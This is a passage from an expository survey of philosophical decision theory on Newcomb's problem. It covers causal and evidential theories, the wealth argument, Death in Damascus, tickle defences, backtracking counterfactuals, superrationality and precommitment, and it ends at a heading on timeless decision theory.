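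James Joyce's 1999 version of causal decision theory uses a method called imaging, which Lewis introduced in 1976. To see how imaging differs from conditional probability, suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| Possible world | Your probability now | Conditional on taking one box | Imaged on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
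| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

To condition on taking one box, you delete the worlds where you take both and scale up the probabilities of the rest. To image, you move the probability of each two-box world to the nearest world where you take one box. The nearest such world to "both boxes, empty" is "one box, empty", because it changes your act but not the past. The probability of a full box stays at 0.5, and taking both is again worth $1,000 more.

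Joyce also gave EDT and CDT a common foundation. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules, such as transitivity, can be described as maximising expected utility under some assignment of probabilities and utilities. Jeffrey had one for EDT, and Armendt published one for CDT in 1986. Joyce's is more general and yields either theory, depending on how one interprets "the probability of S if A". The requirement that preferences be consistent therefore doesn't favour either theory, and the choice between them has to rest on other arguments.

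### The friend who can see into the box

The most persuasive of these arguments for two boxes is Schlesinger's, which needs no formula. It builds on Nozick's well-wisher, who can see into the opaque box and always wants you to take both. In Lewis's terms, he knows which dependency hypothesis is true. You don't, but you know he would tell you to take both boxes under either one. Since you already know his advice, it would be odd to need to hear it, and even odder to go against it.

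The argument is awkward for EDT in particular, because an evidential player would follow the friend's advice if he gave it. Once she knows the box is full, her act is no longer evidence about its contents, so Jeffrey's formula gives $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one. If she knows it is empty, the values are $1,000 and $0. She knows in advance that she would take both boxes after either report, yet without a report she takes only one.

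She also has a reason not to let the friend tell her what is in the box. If the predictor foresees that the friend will tell her and that she will then take both, it leaves the box empty. She would therefore pay a large sum before the game to avoid hearing true, relevant and free information. A causal player sitting in front of the sealed boxes has no such worry, since she will take both anyway. The encyclopedia cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

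One-boxers can reply, correctly, that a player who hears the report is in a different game, and that the predictor made its forecast about somebody who would hear nothing. But the argument works even if the friend never speaks, because it relies only on the principle that you should follow such a friend's advice when you know what it would be. A one-boxer has to reject this principle or explain why it fails when the friend's information is about something that your own choice reveals. This seems to me the most serious drawback of one-boxing.

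### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The intuitive argument for taking one box is that people who do so go home with a million dollars. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, phrased it as the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" Stated more carefully, the argument is that causal theorists make decisions that foreseeably leave them worse off than people who decide in some other way, and that a theory of rational choice should not recommend such decisions.

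Lewis answered that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". By the time they chose, there was no million to take, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He was following Gibbard and Harper, who concluded that a good enough predictor can ensure that irrational people do well. Lewis preferred to call such people "pre-rewarded", since the irrational choice does not cause the reward.

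The causal theorist's best support for this answer comes from sorting the players differently. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Found a full box | 990 players, $1,000,000 each | 10 players, $1,001,000 each |
| Found an empty box | 10 players, $0 each | 990 players, $1,000 each |
| Average for the group | $990,000 | $11,000 |

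The one-boxers are far richer overall. But the two-boxers did $1,000 better among players who faced a full box, and also among players who faced an empty one. A character in *Riches and Rationality* complains that it isn't fair to compare her winnings with her opponent's because "you had more money in front of you". On this view, most one-boxers chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers chose between nothing and $1,000.

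The causal theorist recommends taking both boxes even if the predictor is infallible, though the player may then seem to be choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. The philosopher Howard Sobel argued that infallibility doesn't change the right choice, because the one-boxer, though certain to get the million, would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both.

### Lewis's standoff

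Lewis did not think he had won the argument. He asked whether even one-boxers should accept that a predictor can make irrational people rich, and reluctantly concluded that they need not. In his proof, the predictor announces that from now on it will leave the million only for people it predicts will make the choice that is irrational by Jeffrey's formula, whichever choice that is. If this game were possible, one-boxers would have to admit that being rational in their sense can also lose people money.

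But the game is impossible, because every case leads to a contradiction. Suppose first that taking one box is irrational. Then the predictor fills the box for expected one-boxers, so P(full | one box) is close to 1, P(full | both boxes) is close to 0, and taking one box is rational by Jeffrey's formula. Suppose instead that taking both is irrational. Then the predictor fills the box for expected two-boxers, which makes taking both rational. Finally, suppose the two choices tie. Then the predictor never puts the million in the box, so both probabilities are close to 0 and taking both is better by $1,000, which means the choices do not tie.

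A convincing promise to reward an act makes the act good news, and EDT recommends acts that are good news. So at the moment of choice, a player who follows EDT can never expect the rational option to leave her poor and the irrational one to make her rich. She can consistently say that a causal theorist who does expect this has the wrong theory, and the causal theorist can consistently reply that the expectation proves nothing. Lewis called the result "a standoff". In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Adam Bales similarly argued that the wealth argument does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

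Gibbard and Harper, however, discussed a version with two transparent boxes, which raises a problem for EDT that avoids Lewis's proof. The predictor still fills the larger box only for people it expects to leave the $1,000 behind, but the player sees the contents before choosing. As with the friend's report, EDT then recommends taking both boxes, just as CDT does. Followers of either theory usually find the larger box empty, while people who would leave a visible $1,000 behind usually find $1 million in the larger box. An evidential theorist who thinks those people are foolish has to give the same explanation as Lewis for why she isn't rich.

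### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Lewis's opponents in 1981 were evidential theorists. Later one-boxers rejected both evidential and causal decision theory, and they attacked the claim that the game rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, agree that one can design a problem to favour a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. This is a poor rule in most situations, and nobody would adopt it just because it does well when a reliable predictor pays the agents who follow it and punishes everyone else.

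They think Newcomb's predictor is different because it fills the box according to the act it foresees, however the player arrives at that act. A player could take one box because of Jeffrey's formula, out of habit, or from a dislike of clear boxes, and the million would still be there. In the alphabetical game, by contrast, no option earns the money unless the player chose it by the approved procedure. They call a problem unfair if it pays people for their decision procedure and fair if it pays them for what they are predicted to do. To get rich in Newcomb's problem, a player need only "predictably take one box". They add that calling one-boxers irrational begs the question in a debate about whether one-boxing is rational.

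This is a good reply to the slogan about rewarding irrationality. A causal theorist needs an independent argument that one-boxing is irrational before she can say that the predictor rewards irrationality, and her case for two-boxing then rests on that argument rather than on the slogan. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about unequal options. The predictor paid for a *predicted* act, and the player can no longer affect the prediction, whether or not the predictor considered her reasoning.

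The smoking case, in which a hidden condition causes both the habit and the cancer, shows why average winnings alone cannot settle which choice is rational. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the condition get cancer 99% of the time and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. If 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the condition (figures invented for this example), abstainers average $892,000 and smokers $109,000. An abstainer could ask a smoker why she isn't healthy, and the smoker would rightly answer that giving up would have lost her the $1,000 and left her risk of cancer unchanged.

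Yudkowsky and Soares would smoke, so they accept that answer here, but they need a reason to reject it when a two-boxer gives it. Their reason is that the predictor models the player's decision and the condition does not, so in their view the prediction depends on the decision in a way that the cancer does not. The main disagreement is over whether there is such dependence without causation, and comparing how much money players end up with doesn't resolve it.

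The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes Yudkowsky's earlier principle that a rational person should never end up "envying someone else's mere choices". Envying someone's genes is reasonable if the genes earn the prize. But Rachel, who takes both boxes, envies Irene, who takes one, only for a choice that Rachel could have made herself. A causal theorist would reply that Rachel envies Irene's full box rather than her choice, because if Rachel had made that choice in front of her own box, she would probably have got nothing.

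On CDT, as on Mackie's view, a player who can still shape her character before the prediction should become a one-boxer, and with a 99% accurate predictor she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which it is rational to cultivate the disposition to take one box but irrational to act on it. A two-boxer may have failed to prepare properly and still be choosing correctly in her present situation. Many one-boxers find it strange that rationality should recommend becoming someone who acts irrationally. Two-boxers find it no stranger than paying to take a drug that makes you irrational in order to win a large enough prize.

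### Evidential theorists who wanted both boxes

The case for two boxes was strong enough that some evidential theorists tried to show that their own theory supported it. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational player's choice comes from her beliefs and desires, which the predictor also used. If she knows her beliefs and desires, her choice tells her nothing more about the prediction. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full whichever act she chooses, so taking both is better by $1,000 under Jeffrey's formula. This is the tickle defence, which Nozick anticipated in his footnote. It fails for a player who doesn't know her beliefs and desires that well, and Simon Huttegger, who has developed the approach, notes that EDT and CDT may still recommend different choices if the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does.

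Jeffrey tried another method, proposing that you should choose only a *ratifiable* option, one that still looks best by the probabilities you would have once you had finally decided on it. Suppose you have decided to take one box but have not yet reached for it. You now think it 99% likely that the million is there, so taking both would bring $991,000 on average instead of $990,000, and one-boxing is not ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, you think it only 1% likely that the million is there, but taking both would still bring $11,000 on average instead of $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey later acknowledged that this test does not make the two theories agree in every case, and Joyce objected that the reason for using it was causal to begin with. The test also became important to causal theorists, because they had a problem in which no option passes it.

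### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper described this problem in the same paper that set out their theory. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their version of the story. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The terrified man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

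Suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and that he will die if and only if he is in the city it names at the appointed time. Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let p be his probability that the book names Damascus. Going to Aleppo is worth 100p and staying in Damascus is worth 100(1 − p).

If p is 0.6, CDT recommends Aleppo, by 60 to 40. But once he decides on Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo. If Death is right 99% of the time, p falls to 0.01, and the values become 1 for Aleppo and 99 for Damascus, so he should stay. As soon as he decides to stay, p rises to 0.99 and Aleppo looks better again. Whichever city he settles on, the other then has the higher expected value under CDT.

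As Armendt notes, a two-boxer who becomes more confident that she will take both boxes also becomes more confident that the opaque box is empty, but this gives her no reason to switch. Her advantage from taking both stays at $1,000, whereas in Death in Damascus the advantage of going to one city over the other changes sign as the agent becomes more confident of going there.

Harper suggested in 1986 that the man should toss a coin. If Death cannot predict how it will land, the man has an even chance of surviving, which is much better than 1 in 100, and he has no reason to regret tossing it. But Paul Weirich imagined a Death who knows when someone is randomising and finds him wherever he is. Armendt also warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it.

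Skyrms, whose 1982 paper has a "mean demon" in Death's role, offered an answer for a man without a coin. He treated deliberation as a gradual process. When Aleppo looks better, the man becomes somewhat more inclined to go there, adjusts his opinion about the book, and compares the cities again. On plausible assumptions, his beliefs settle at p = 0.5, where the cities are equally good and he has no further reason to change his mind. He can then pick either.

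Armendt thinks this removes the difficulty, because a rational choice should use all the relevant beliefs you have when you make it, including what you have learned about yourself by deliberating. CDT's advice changes only because the man's beliefs do. This answers the charge that CDT contradicts itself, but "pick either" is less satisfactory when the problem is slightly asymmetric, as in Reed Richter's 1984 version, where the journey to Aleppo subtracts 10 points. The two options are now equally good when 100p − 10 = 100(1 − p), so the man's beliefs settle at p = 0.55, and CDT still rates them equally. An ordinary adviser would surely tell him to stay, since Death will almost certainly find him in either city and staying at least spares him the journey. EDT also recommends staying, which it values at 1, against −9 for going.

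The encyclopedia treats instability as an open problem that calls for a more general version of CDT, and denies that it refutes the theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* instead uses problems of this type to argue for replacing both CDT and EDT with functional decision theory.

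## 1979 to 2006: defences of one-boxing before timeless decision theory

Before timeless decision theory and its successor, functional decision theory, defenders of one-boxing had to rely on existing ideas. Some kept evidential decision theory and tried to stop it from giving bad advice about smoking. Others argued about what the box would have contained if the player had chosen differently, compared the predictor to a copy of the player, or treated the important decision as one made before the prediction.

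### The smoker's craving

The smoking case is a stronger objection to EDT than Newcomb's problem, because nearly everyone agrees on the answer. Jeffrey worked through it in *Decision*, a later chapter on his own theory, using Fisher's hypothesis that a gene inclines people to smoke and separately gives them cancer. In his example, a smoker thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad version of the gene. People who have it continue smoking 90% of the time and get cancer 20% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 50% and 1%. Once we know which version someone has, whether they smoke is no further evidence about whether they will get cancer.

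Of 1,000 smokers like her, 620 continue, and 9.3% of them get cancer. Of the 380 who quit, 2.5% get it. Suppose she values continuing without cancer at 100, quitting without cancer at 95, continuing with cancer at 1 and quitting with cancer at 0 (values chosen here to match Jeffrey's results). Under EDT, continuing then has an expected value of 90.8 and quitting 92.6, so quitting is the better choice under EDT, although it would not protect her from cancer.

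In his tickle defence, Ellery Eells asks how the gene makes people smoke. If the smoker is rational, it presumably does so by giving her a craving (the "tickle"), and she can feel whether she has one. The craving may be evidence that she has the gene, but once she has noticed it, smoking provides no further evidence. Her chance of cancer, p, is then the same whether she continues or quits. Continuing is worth p + 100(1 − p) and quitting is worth 95(1 − p), a difference of 5 − 4p in favour of continuing. That is positive for every value of p, so EDT now permits smoking.

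### Does self-knowledge lead to two boxes?

To apply the same argument to Newcomb's problem, Eells generalised the craving into what he called a metatickle, the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Once she has this knowledge, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

The timing of this knowledge matters a good deal. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes one version of Eells's argument, in which the agent calculates the desirability of each act, leans towards one, and then recalculates given that leaning. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why Brian Skyrms thought this process could stall. An evidential player prefers one box as long as choosing it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001. While undecided, she thinks it raises the probability by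 much more, so she leans towards one box. As she grows surer of her choice, she learns more about herself, and the evidential difference between the two acts shrinks. When it falls below 0.001, two boxes look better and she leans back towards them. She ends up, in Skyrms's words, "almost sure that one box is the way to go".

Huttegger thinks the player has no good reason to stop deliberating when the two acts look equally valuable, because she can still have something to learn about how she decides. In his model she keeps reflecting, the correlation between her act and the prediction keeps fading, and she eventually takes both boxes. The exception is still the player who believes the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does. Huttegger points out that such a player must think something other than her beliefs, her desires and the rule she endorses is influencing her choice.

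Lewis objected in 1981 that even if the tickle defence works for fully rational people, a theory of choice should also advise partly rational people, including those who cannot tell how strong their own desires are. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of evidential and causal decision theory, and that nobody can be guided by a decision theory without access to the beliefs and desires it takes as inputs.

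The tickle defence lets EDT recommend smoking in the smoking case, but the same reasoning, applied thoroughly to Newcomb's problem, leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes, which loses the million. A one-boxer can still defend both smoking and one-boxing if she can feel her craving but cannot detect whatever the predictor has noticed about her. Her reason for taking one box then depends, oddly, on not knowing herself very well.

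### Deciding and doing

Jeffrey's ratifiability test was another attempt to make EDT recommend taking both boxes. It rejects any option that stops looking best once you have decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, says that examples like Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that conditional expected utility does not always measure how choiceworthy an act is. The test also changes EDT's advice about smoking. A smoker who has firmly decided to quit already has whatever evidence that decision gives about her gene. Continuing would still be better by 5 − 4p, so quitting fails the test, while continuing passes it.

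This works only if the act provides no evidence beyond what the decision already provides. Bas van Fraassen gave Jeffrey a counterexample, which Armendt discusses in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*. Two prisoners who are psychological twins must each choose whether to betray the other, and each may fail to carry out the decision. Suppose one of them has decided to betray, but thinks that if she slips and stays silent, her twin has probably slipped too. Her act is then evidence about her twin's act even after she has decided. Jeffrey's formula can therefore still favour staying silent, in which case her decision to betray is not ratifiable. EDT with the ratifiability test thus still disagrees with CDT in this case.

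In *Decision*, Jeffrey went further and doubted that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all, because they supply too many probabilities. Suppose you know that 99% of one-boxers find a full box, that 1% of two-boxers do, and that one-boxers take 99% of the full boxes. Then exactly half of all players take one box. If those are your own fixed probabilities, your probability of taking one box has to stay at one half however long you deliberate, whereas making a decision should move it towards 0 or 1. Jeffrey said that the smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis is not so much making up her mind as "trying to discover how it is already made up".

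The arithmetic is right, but the usual story includes only the first two percentages. The third can change as the player makes up her mind, so nothing prevents her from deciding. Jeffrey's doubt is better founded in the smoking case. The figures there describe how often people with each gene end up smoking, so a smoker who knew her gene would already have a fixed probability of continuing.

### Ahmed keeps the million

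Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) defends EDT and accepts its recommendation to take one box. Ahmed thinks a choice should depend on what it is evidence for. He still endorses the tickle defence for smoking, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a critical commentary on the book's fourth chapter. In that chapter, Ahmed looks for realistic cases in which EDT gives obviously bad advice. He rejects most candidates and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which EDT recommends cooperating, CDT recommends betrayal, and neither answer is obviously wrong.

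One candidate came from van Fraassen, who imagined a gene that also affects whether an intention to smoke succeeds. Ahmed replied that the smoker's real choice is then between not smoking and *trying* to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try.

The commentary accepts this reply but objects to the assumption that a rational person must know what she wants. Someone can reliably choose the act that best serves her desires without being able to say what they are, just as people can speak grammatically without knowing any rules of grammar. Ahmed suggested that deliberation would reveal the desire, because a smoker who is becoming sure that she will smoke is also learning that she wants to. The commentary answers that she learns this too late. If she is already certain that she will smoke, she has made up her mind, and the probability of cancer given that she does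 not smoke is undefined. If she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news about her chances of cancer.

The commentary describes a version in which the tickle is missing. The bad gene causes a desire to smoke so overwhelming that everyone who has it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has a mild desire at most. You lack the gene and have a mild desire, but you can't tell by introspection how strong it is. If you abstain, you can be confident that you lack the gene, and you would much prefer to avoid cancer, so EDT recommends abstaining. The commentary expresses some doubt that the story is coherent, but if it is, EDT gives bad advice. It does not matter much that the case is far-fetched, since Newcomb's problem is too.

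Ahmed also attacked CDT directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of his objections rely on a disputed principle about series of choices. Causal theorists commonly reply that a person controls each choice only when its time comes, so a series is rational if every choice in it is. Even if Ahmed's objections succeed, they would show only that CDT is wrong, not that EDT is right.

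### Horgan: "the million would be there"

Causal theorists had built their formula on conditionals such as "if I took one box, the million would be there", and had insisted on a reading that holds the past fixed. The philosopher Terence Horgan questioned that reading in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981). He appealed to the standard account, on which we evaluate such a conditional by considering the possible world most like ours in which I take one box. But likeness is vague and can be measured in more than one way.

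Suppose I am actually going to take both boxes and the opaque box is empty. If having the same past matters most to similarity between worlds, then in the nearest world where I take one box, the opaque box is still empty and the predictor has made a rare mistake. If it matters more that the predictor is right, the nearest such world has a slightly different past, a correct prediction and a full box. Stalnaker's formula recommends taking one box on this second, backtracking reading.

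Horgan based his case for backtracking on what the player believes about the actual world. She is almost certain that the predictor is right, so she expects either to take one box and find the million or to take both and find $1,000. The two-boxer asks her to compare her winnings with those in a world where the predictor was wrong, which she is almost certain is not her own. A causal theorist would answer that the same is true of any option a person has decided against. A careful pedestrian is almost certain that she will not step in front of a bus, but she still stays on the pavement because of what would happen if she did.

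The ordinary meaning of the words does not decide the matter. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out an odd result of the causal theorist's reading. Even if the predictor is always right, either "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted it" or "if I were to two-box, the predictor would have predicted it" has to be false, because the forecast stays the same whichever choice the player imagines making. English speakers would probably accept both sentences, and they often backtrack when they talk about the past.

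The better objection to Horgan's reading is about how to choose, not about language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate. When deciding between them, she should not imagine that if she chose chocolate she would have preferred it. She should hold her basic desires fixed and ask what each option would bring. Horgan's reading also revives the smoking problem. "If I quit, I would turn out not to have the gene" is a backtracking conditional too, and a smoker who reasoned with it would give up cigarettes without any benefit. A one-boxer who wants to avoid that result needs a reason to backtrack to a prediction but not to a gene.

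John Martin Fischer argued that the question is irrelevant because a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replied that the argument is ingenious but fails. Horgan became less confident, and in a 1985 paper he called the dispute a stalemate. He had shown that the causal theorist's reading is a choice that needs defending, but not that it is wrong.

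### Lewis's proof about prisoners

In 1979 Lewis made the one-boxer's case easier to picture by replacing the predictor with another person, although he wanted to support two-boxing. He set up a prisoner's dilemma with the same sums of money as Newcomb's problem. Two people sit in separate rooms, each with a clear box holding $1,000 that she can take or leave. If she leaves it, the other player receives $1 million.

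| | The other player leaves her thousand | The other player takes her thousand |
|---|---|---|
| You leave your thousand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take your thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and again nothing you do now can affect whether you get the million. The only difference is that the million depends on the other player's choice instead of a prediction of yours.

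Lewis removed this difference in stages. Newcomb's problem doesn't require anyone to believe a forecast, because a machine could fill the box whenever some process gives a result that *would* justify predicting that you will leave the thousand. The best such process is simulation, in which someone makes a replica of you, puts it in a replica of your situation and sees what it does. Lewis suggested that the replica could be a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. It doesn't have to be very accurate, since the two theories conflict once the predictions are more than 50.05% reliable. The most easily available replica of you, though a crude one, is another person facing the same choice, such as the other player. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side, with each player acting as the other's predictor.

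Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that the other player will choose as you do. By Jeffrey's formula, leaving the thousand is worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000, and taking it is worth 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $1,001,000 = $401,000. If you think your choices are as unrelated as two coin tosses, the theories agree that you should take the thousand.

Lewis would take the thousand even if he were certain that both players would choose alike, because the other player's choice does not depend on his. He called this "ratting", and joked that he chose the name because he considered the act rational. His proof established that anyone who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and that anyone who rats on such a partner should two-box. It also made Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as a fantasy, because prisoners' dilemmas are, as he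 wrote, "deplorably common in real life".

*Realistic Newcomb Problems* uses the player as her own replica. You have swallowed a pill that prevents you from forming memories for a few minutes. Someone shows you a clear box with $10 in it and an opaque box, and explains that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill. If you took only the opaque box then, it holds $1,000 for your favourite charity today. If you took both, it is empty. You have watched other people play on many successive days, each making the same choice every time. The game needs only a drug and a fairly consistent person, not a superhuman predictor. Yesterday's choice is over, but it is hard to see it as unrelated to how you reason now.

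### Hofstadter's superrational players

The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the opposite conclusion from Lewis in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He argued that if a game is the same for every player and has a single rational choice, rational players will all make that choice. Each player can work this out, so each knows that either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect. Everyone does better if all cooperate, so cooperation must be the rational choice. Hofstadter called people who reason this way superrational. A superrational player takes into account that the others are superrational too.

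Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once, by telephone or letter, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 (6 × $5 + 13 × $1) and each cooperator earned $15 (5 × $3).

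The result disappointed Hofstadter, but it does not refute his argument, which applies only to people who reason alike and know it. It does show that this condition may rarely hold, even among friends he had chosen partly for their interest in such puzzles. A causal theorist will also notice a gap in the argument. If all rational players choose alike, then they all cooperate or all defect, but it doesn't follow that any one of them can choose which. If dominance reasoning is correct, rational players all defect, know that they will, and regret it.

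Lewis noted that Lawrence Davis had argued in 1977 for cooperation between partners who are alike because both are rational, and added that partners may also be alike because they share irrational habits. A one-boxer can use either kind of similarity, but Hofstadter's argument covers only similarity that comes from being rational.

### Leslie's mirror universe

Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, tried to close the gap by describing a copy so perfect that the causal theorist's attitude seems perverse. You walk across a plain and meet what looks like a huge mirror, but you put out your hand and touch flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the person in front of you is your double. If you throw a stone and kill a bird, your double kills one too. You do not cause the second death, but you can ensure it by throwing, and that is all you need to do if you want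 a bird dead on the far side.

Leslie called this relation quasi-causation. He meant something stronger than evidence. Throwing makes you confident that your double throws, but it is also true that if you were to throw, he would. Your double's throw quasi-causes yours as well, and the relation can run backwards in time if the double acts earlier. Suppose a predictor has already watched a fast computer model of you choose. By leaving the clear box shut, you quasi-cause the model to have left its own clear box shut, and seeing the model do so caused the predictor to put the million in.

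Leslie answered prisoners who rely on dominance with the case of an actor who watches you and copies your every move, with an occasional slip. You each have a button marked CONFESS and another marked DON'T. If you both press CONFESS, you get a thousand minutes of freedom, and if you both press DON'T, you get a million. The usual four-cell table still shows that confessing gets you a thousand minutes more whatever the actor does. But the table is misleading because the actor's move depends on yours, and a causal theorist would agree. Leslie claimed that the table is misleading in just the same way when a computer replica takes the actor's place, because you can rely on the replica as much as on the actor.

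He thought that weak quasi-causation also counts. If he votes, people who resemble him will tend to vote too, perhaps hundreds of them, and this could be a better reason to vote than the tiny chance of breaking a tie. He conceded that some of these people belong to the other party. Nobody knows how strong such correlations are, and a voter who has thought about quasi-causation may have very few replicas.

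Leslie's most useful distinction is between behaviour and the factors that produce it. He holds that you can quasi-cause behaviour that springs from factors like your own, but not the factors themselves. If twins share a gene that makes them behave alike, one twin's smoking may quasi-cause the other to smoke, but it does not quasi-cause either twin to have the gene or the disease that comes from it. This gives a one-boxer a principled reason to smoke that doesn't depend on a tickle or on any special ignorance of herself.

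The principle is hard to justify. In a deterministic universe, your throwing a stone guarantees that your double throws one, but it also guarantees that the universe began in a state that would lead to this. If guaranteeing is enough for quasi-causation, you quasi-cause that initial state. Otherwise, Leslie needs to explain what else quasi-causation requires, and his stories about birds and buttons only show where we feel it is present. Lewis could also accept every guarantee in these stories and still deny that the million depends on what he takes.

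### Making up your mind early

The remaining defence is about timing. Causal and evidential theorists agree that it is worth becoming a one-boxer before the prediction, but disagree about whether you should then take one box.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that you should keep to a disposition that was worth having. He compared two kinds of people in a prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser does what benefits her most at each choice, so she defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she takes to be another constrained maximiser, and otherwise defects. Gauthier supposed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

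With Hofstadter's payoffs and some invented chances, we can see when constraint pays. Suppose half the population is constrained. When two constrained people meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained person meets a straightforward one, she is fooled 10% of the time and cooperates with a defector. Then:

- a constrained maximiser averages 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.75
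- a straightforward maximiser averages 0.5 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.20

If constrained people recognised each other only half the time and straightforward people fooled them half the time, constrained people would average 1.25 and straightforward people 2.00, so constraint would be a mistake. Constraint does better when people are good enough at reading one another, much as one-boxing does better on average when the predictor is accurate enough.

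So far a causal theorist can agree, because other people's treatment of you is an effect of your disposition. Gauthier's distinctive claim is that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. On this view, someone who was right to become a one-boxer is right to leave the $1,000 behind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit had already described a case that makes the claim doubtful. A robber threatens to kill your children unless you open the safe. You take a drug that makes you wildly irrational for a while, and the robber sees that threats no longer work on you. It was rational to take the drug, but that does not make what you do under its influence rational. Gauthier needs a reason to think that leaving the $1,000 is different.

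It is also unclear whether you can form the intention at all. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire offers you $1 million if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account before the time comes to drink. You do not have to drink the toxin, but you must form the intention without using hypnosis or giving yourself a new reason to drink, such as a side bet.

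By the time you would drink Kavka's toxin tomorrow afternoon, you will have been paid or not for intending to drink it, and you will have no reason to make yourself ill. If you expect this, you can't sincerely intend tonight to drink it. Kavka concluded that we cannot form intentions at will, because they depend on our reasons for acting and not on the benefits of having the intention. A causal theorist preparing for Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty. She would like to resolve to take one box, but she knows that when the time comes she will think taking both is better by $1,000. She could sign a contract to forfeit $2,000 if she takes both, which would make taking one box rational under CDT, but the standard problem includes no such contract. Someone who agrees with Gauthier thinks that keeping the resolution will be rational, so she can make it sincerely, and the predictor will see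 that she has.

Simon Burgess stated the causal theorist's view of timing most clearly, in 2004. He divided the problem into a stage before the predictor has gathered its information, when you should commit to one box, and a stage after, when you should take both if you are still free to choose. He did not recommend planning to switch. He argued that nearly all the money depends on the first stage.

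This explains well why both answers are appealing, but it leaves out the case that one-boxers care about most. Nozick's player may first hear of the game when the sealed boxes are already in front of her, so she either had no earlier stage in which to prepare or did not know that she was in one. Burgess tells her to take both boxes. One-boxers think that even she should take only one, and that the predictor will have foreseen whether she would. Commitment can support that answer only if a person can somehow be bound by a resolution that she never made but would have made if asked.

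### Drescher's means without causes

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, defended one-boxing in *Good and Real* (2006), a book about how choice, consciousness and ethics fit into a deterministic universe. He held that a choice can be a means to an outcome without causing it. In a deterministic universe, it is already settled whether you will cross a busy street and whether you will get to the other side. You still have reason to look for cars, because what happens depends on how you choose, even though you cannot change what was always going to happen. Drescher thought that people who take both boxes make the same kind of mistake as someone who sees no point in looking for cars. They conclude that their choice is useless for getting a full box because the contents are already fixed.

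Drescher called the connection between the choice and the box's contents a subjunctive link, meaning that the box *would* be full if you took it alone. In this he resembles Horgan and Leslie. But he did not want to return to EDT, because he agreed that some correlations give you no reason to act. He also applied the view to the version with transparent boxes, where, unlike a follower of EDT or CDT, he would leave the $1,000 even when he could see the million.

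Drescher's book gave no formula to replace Jeffrey's or Lewis's. When you imagine choosing differently, his approach requires the forecast in Newcomb's problem to change with your choice, but the gene in the smoking problem to stay fixed. He could explain why this was right in particular examples, but he had no general procedure for working out which facts should vary with a choice.

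## 2008 to 2010: timeless decision theory

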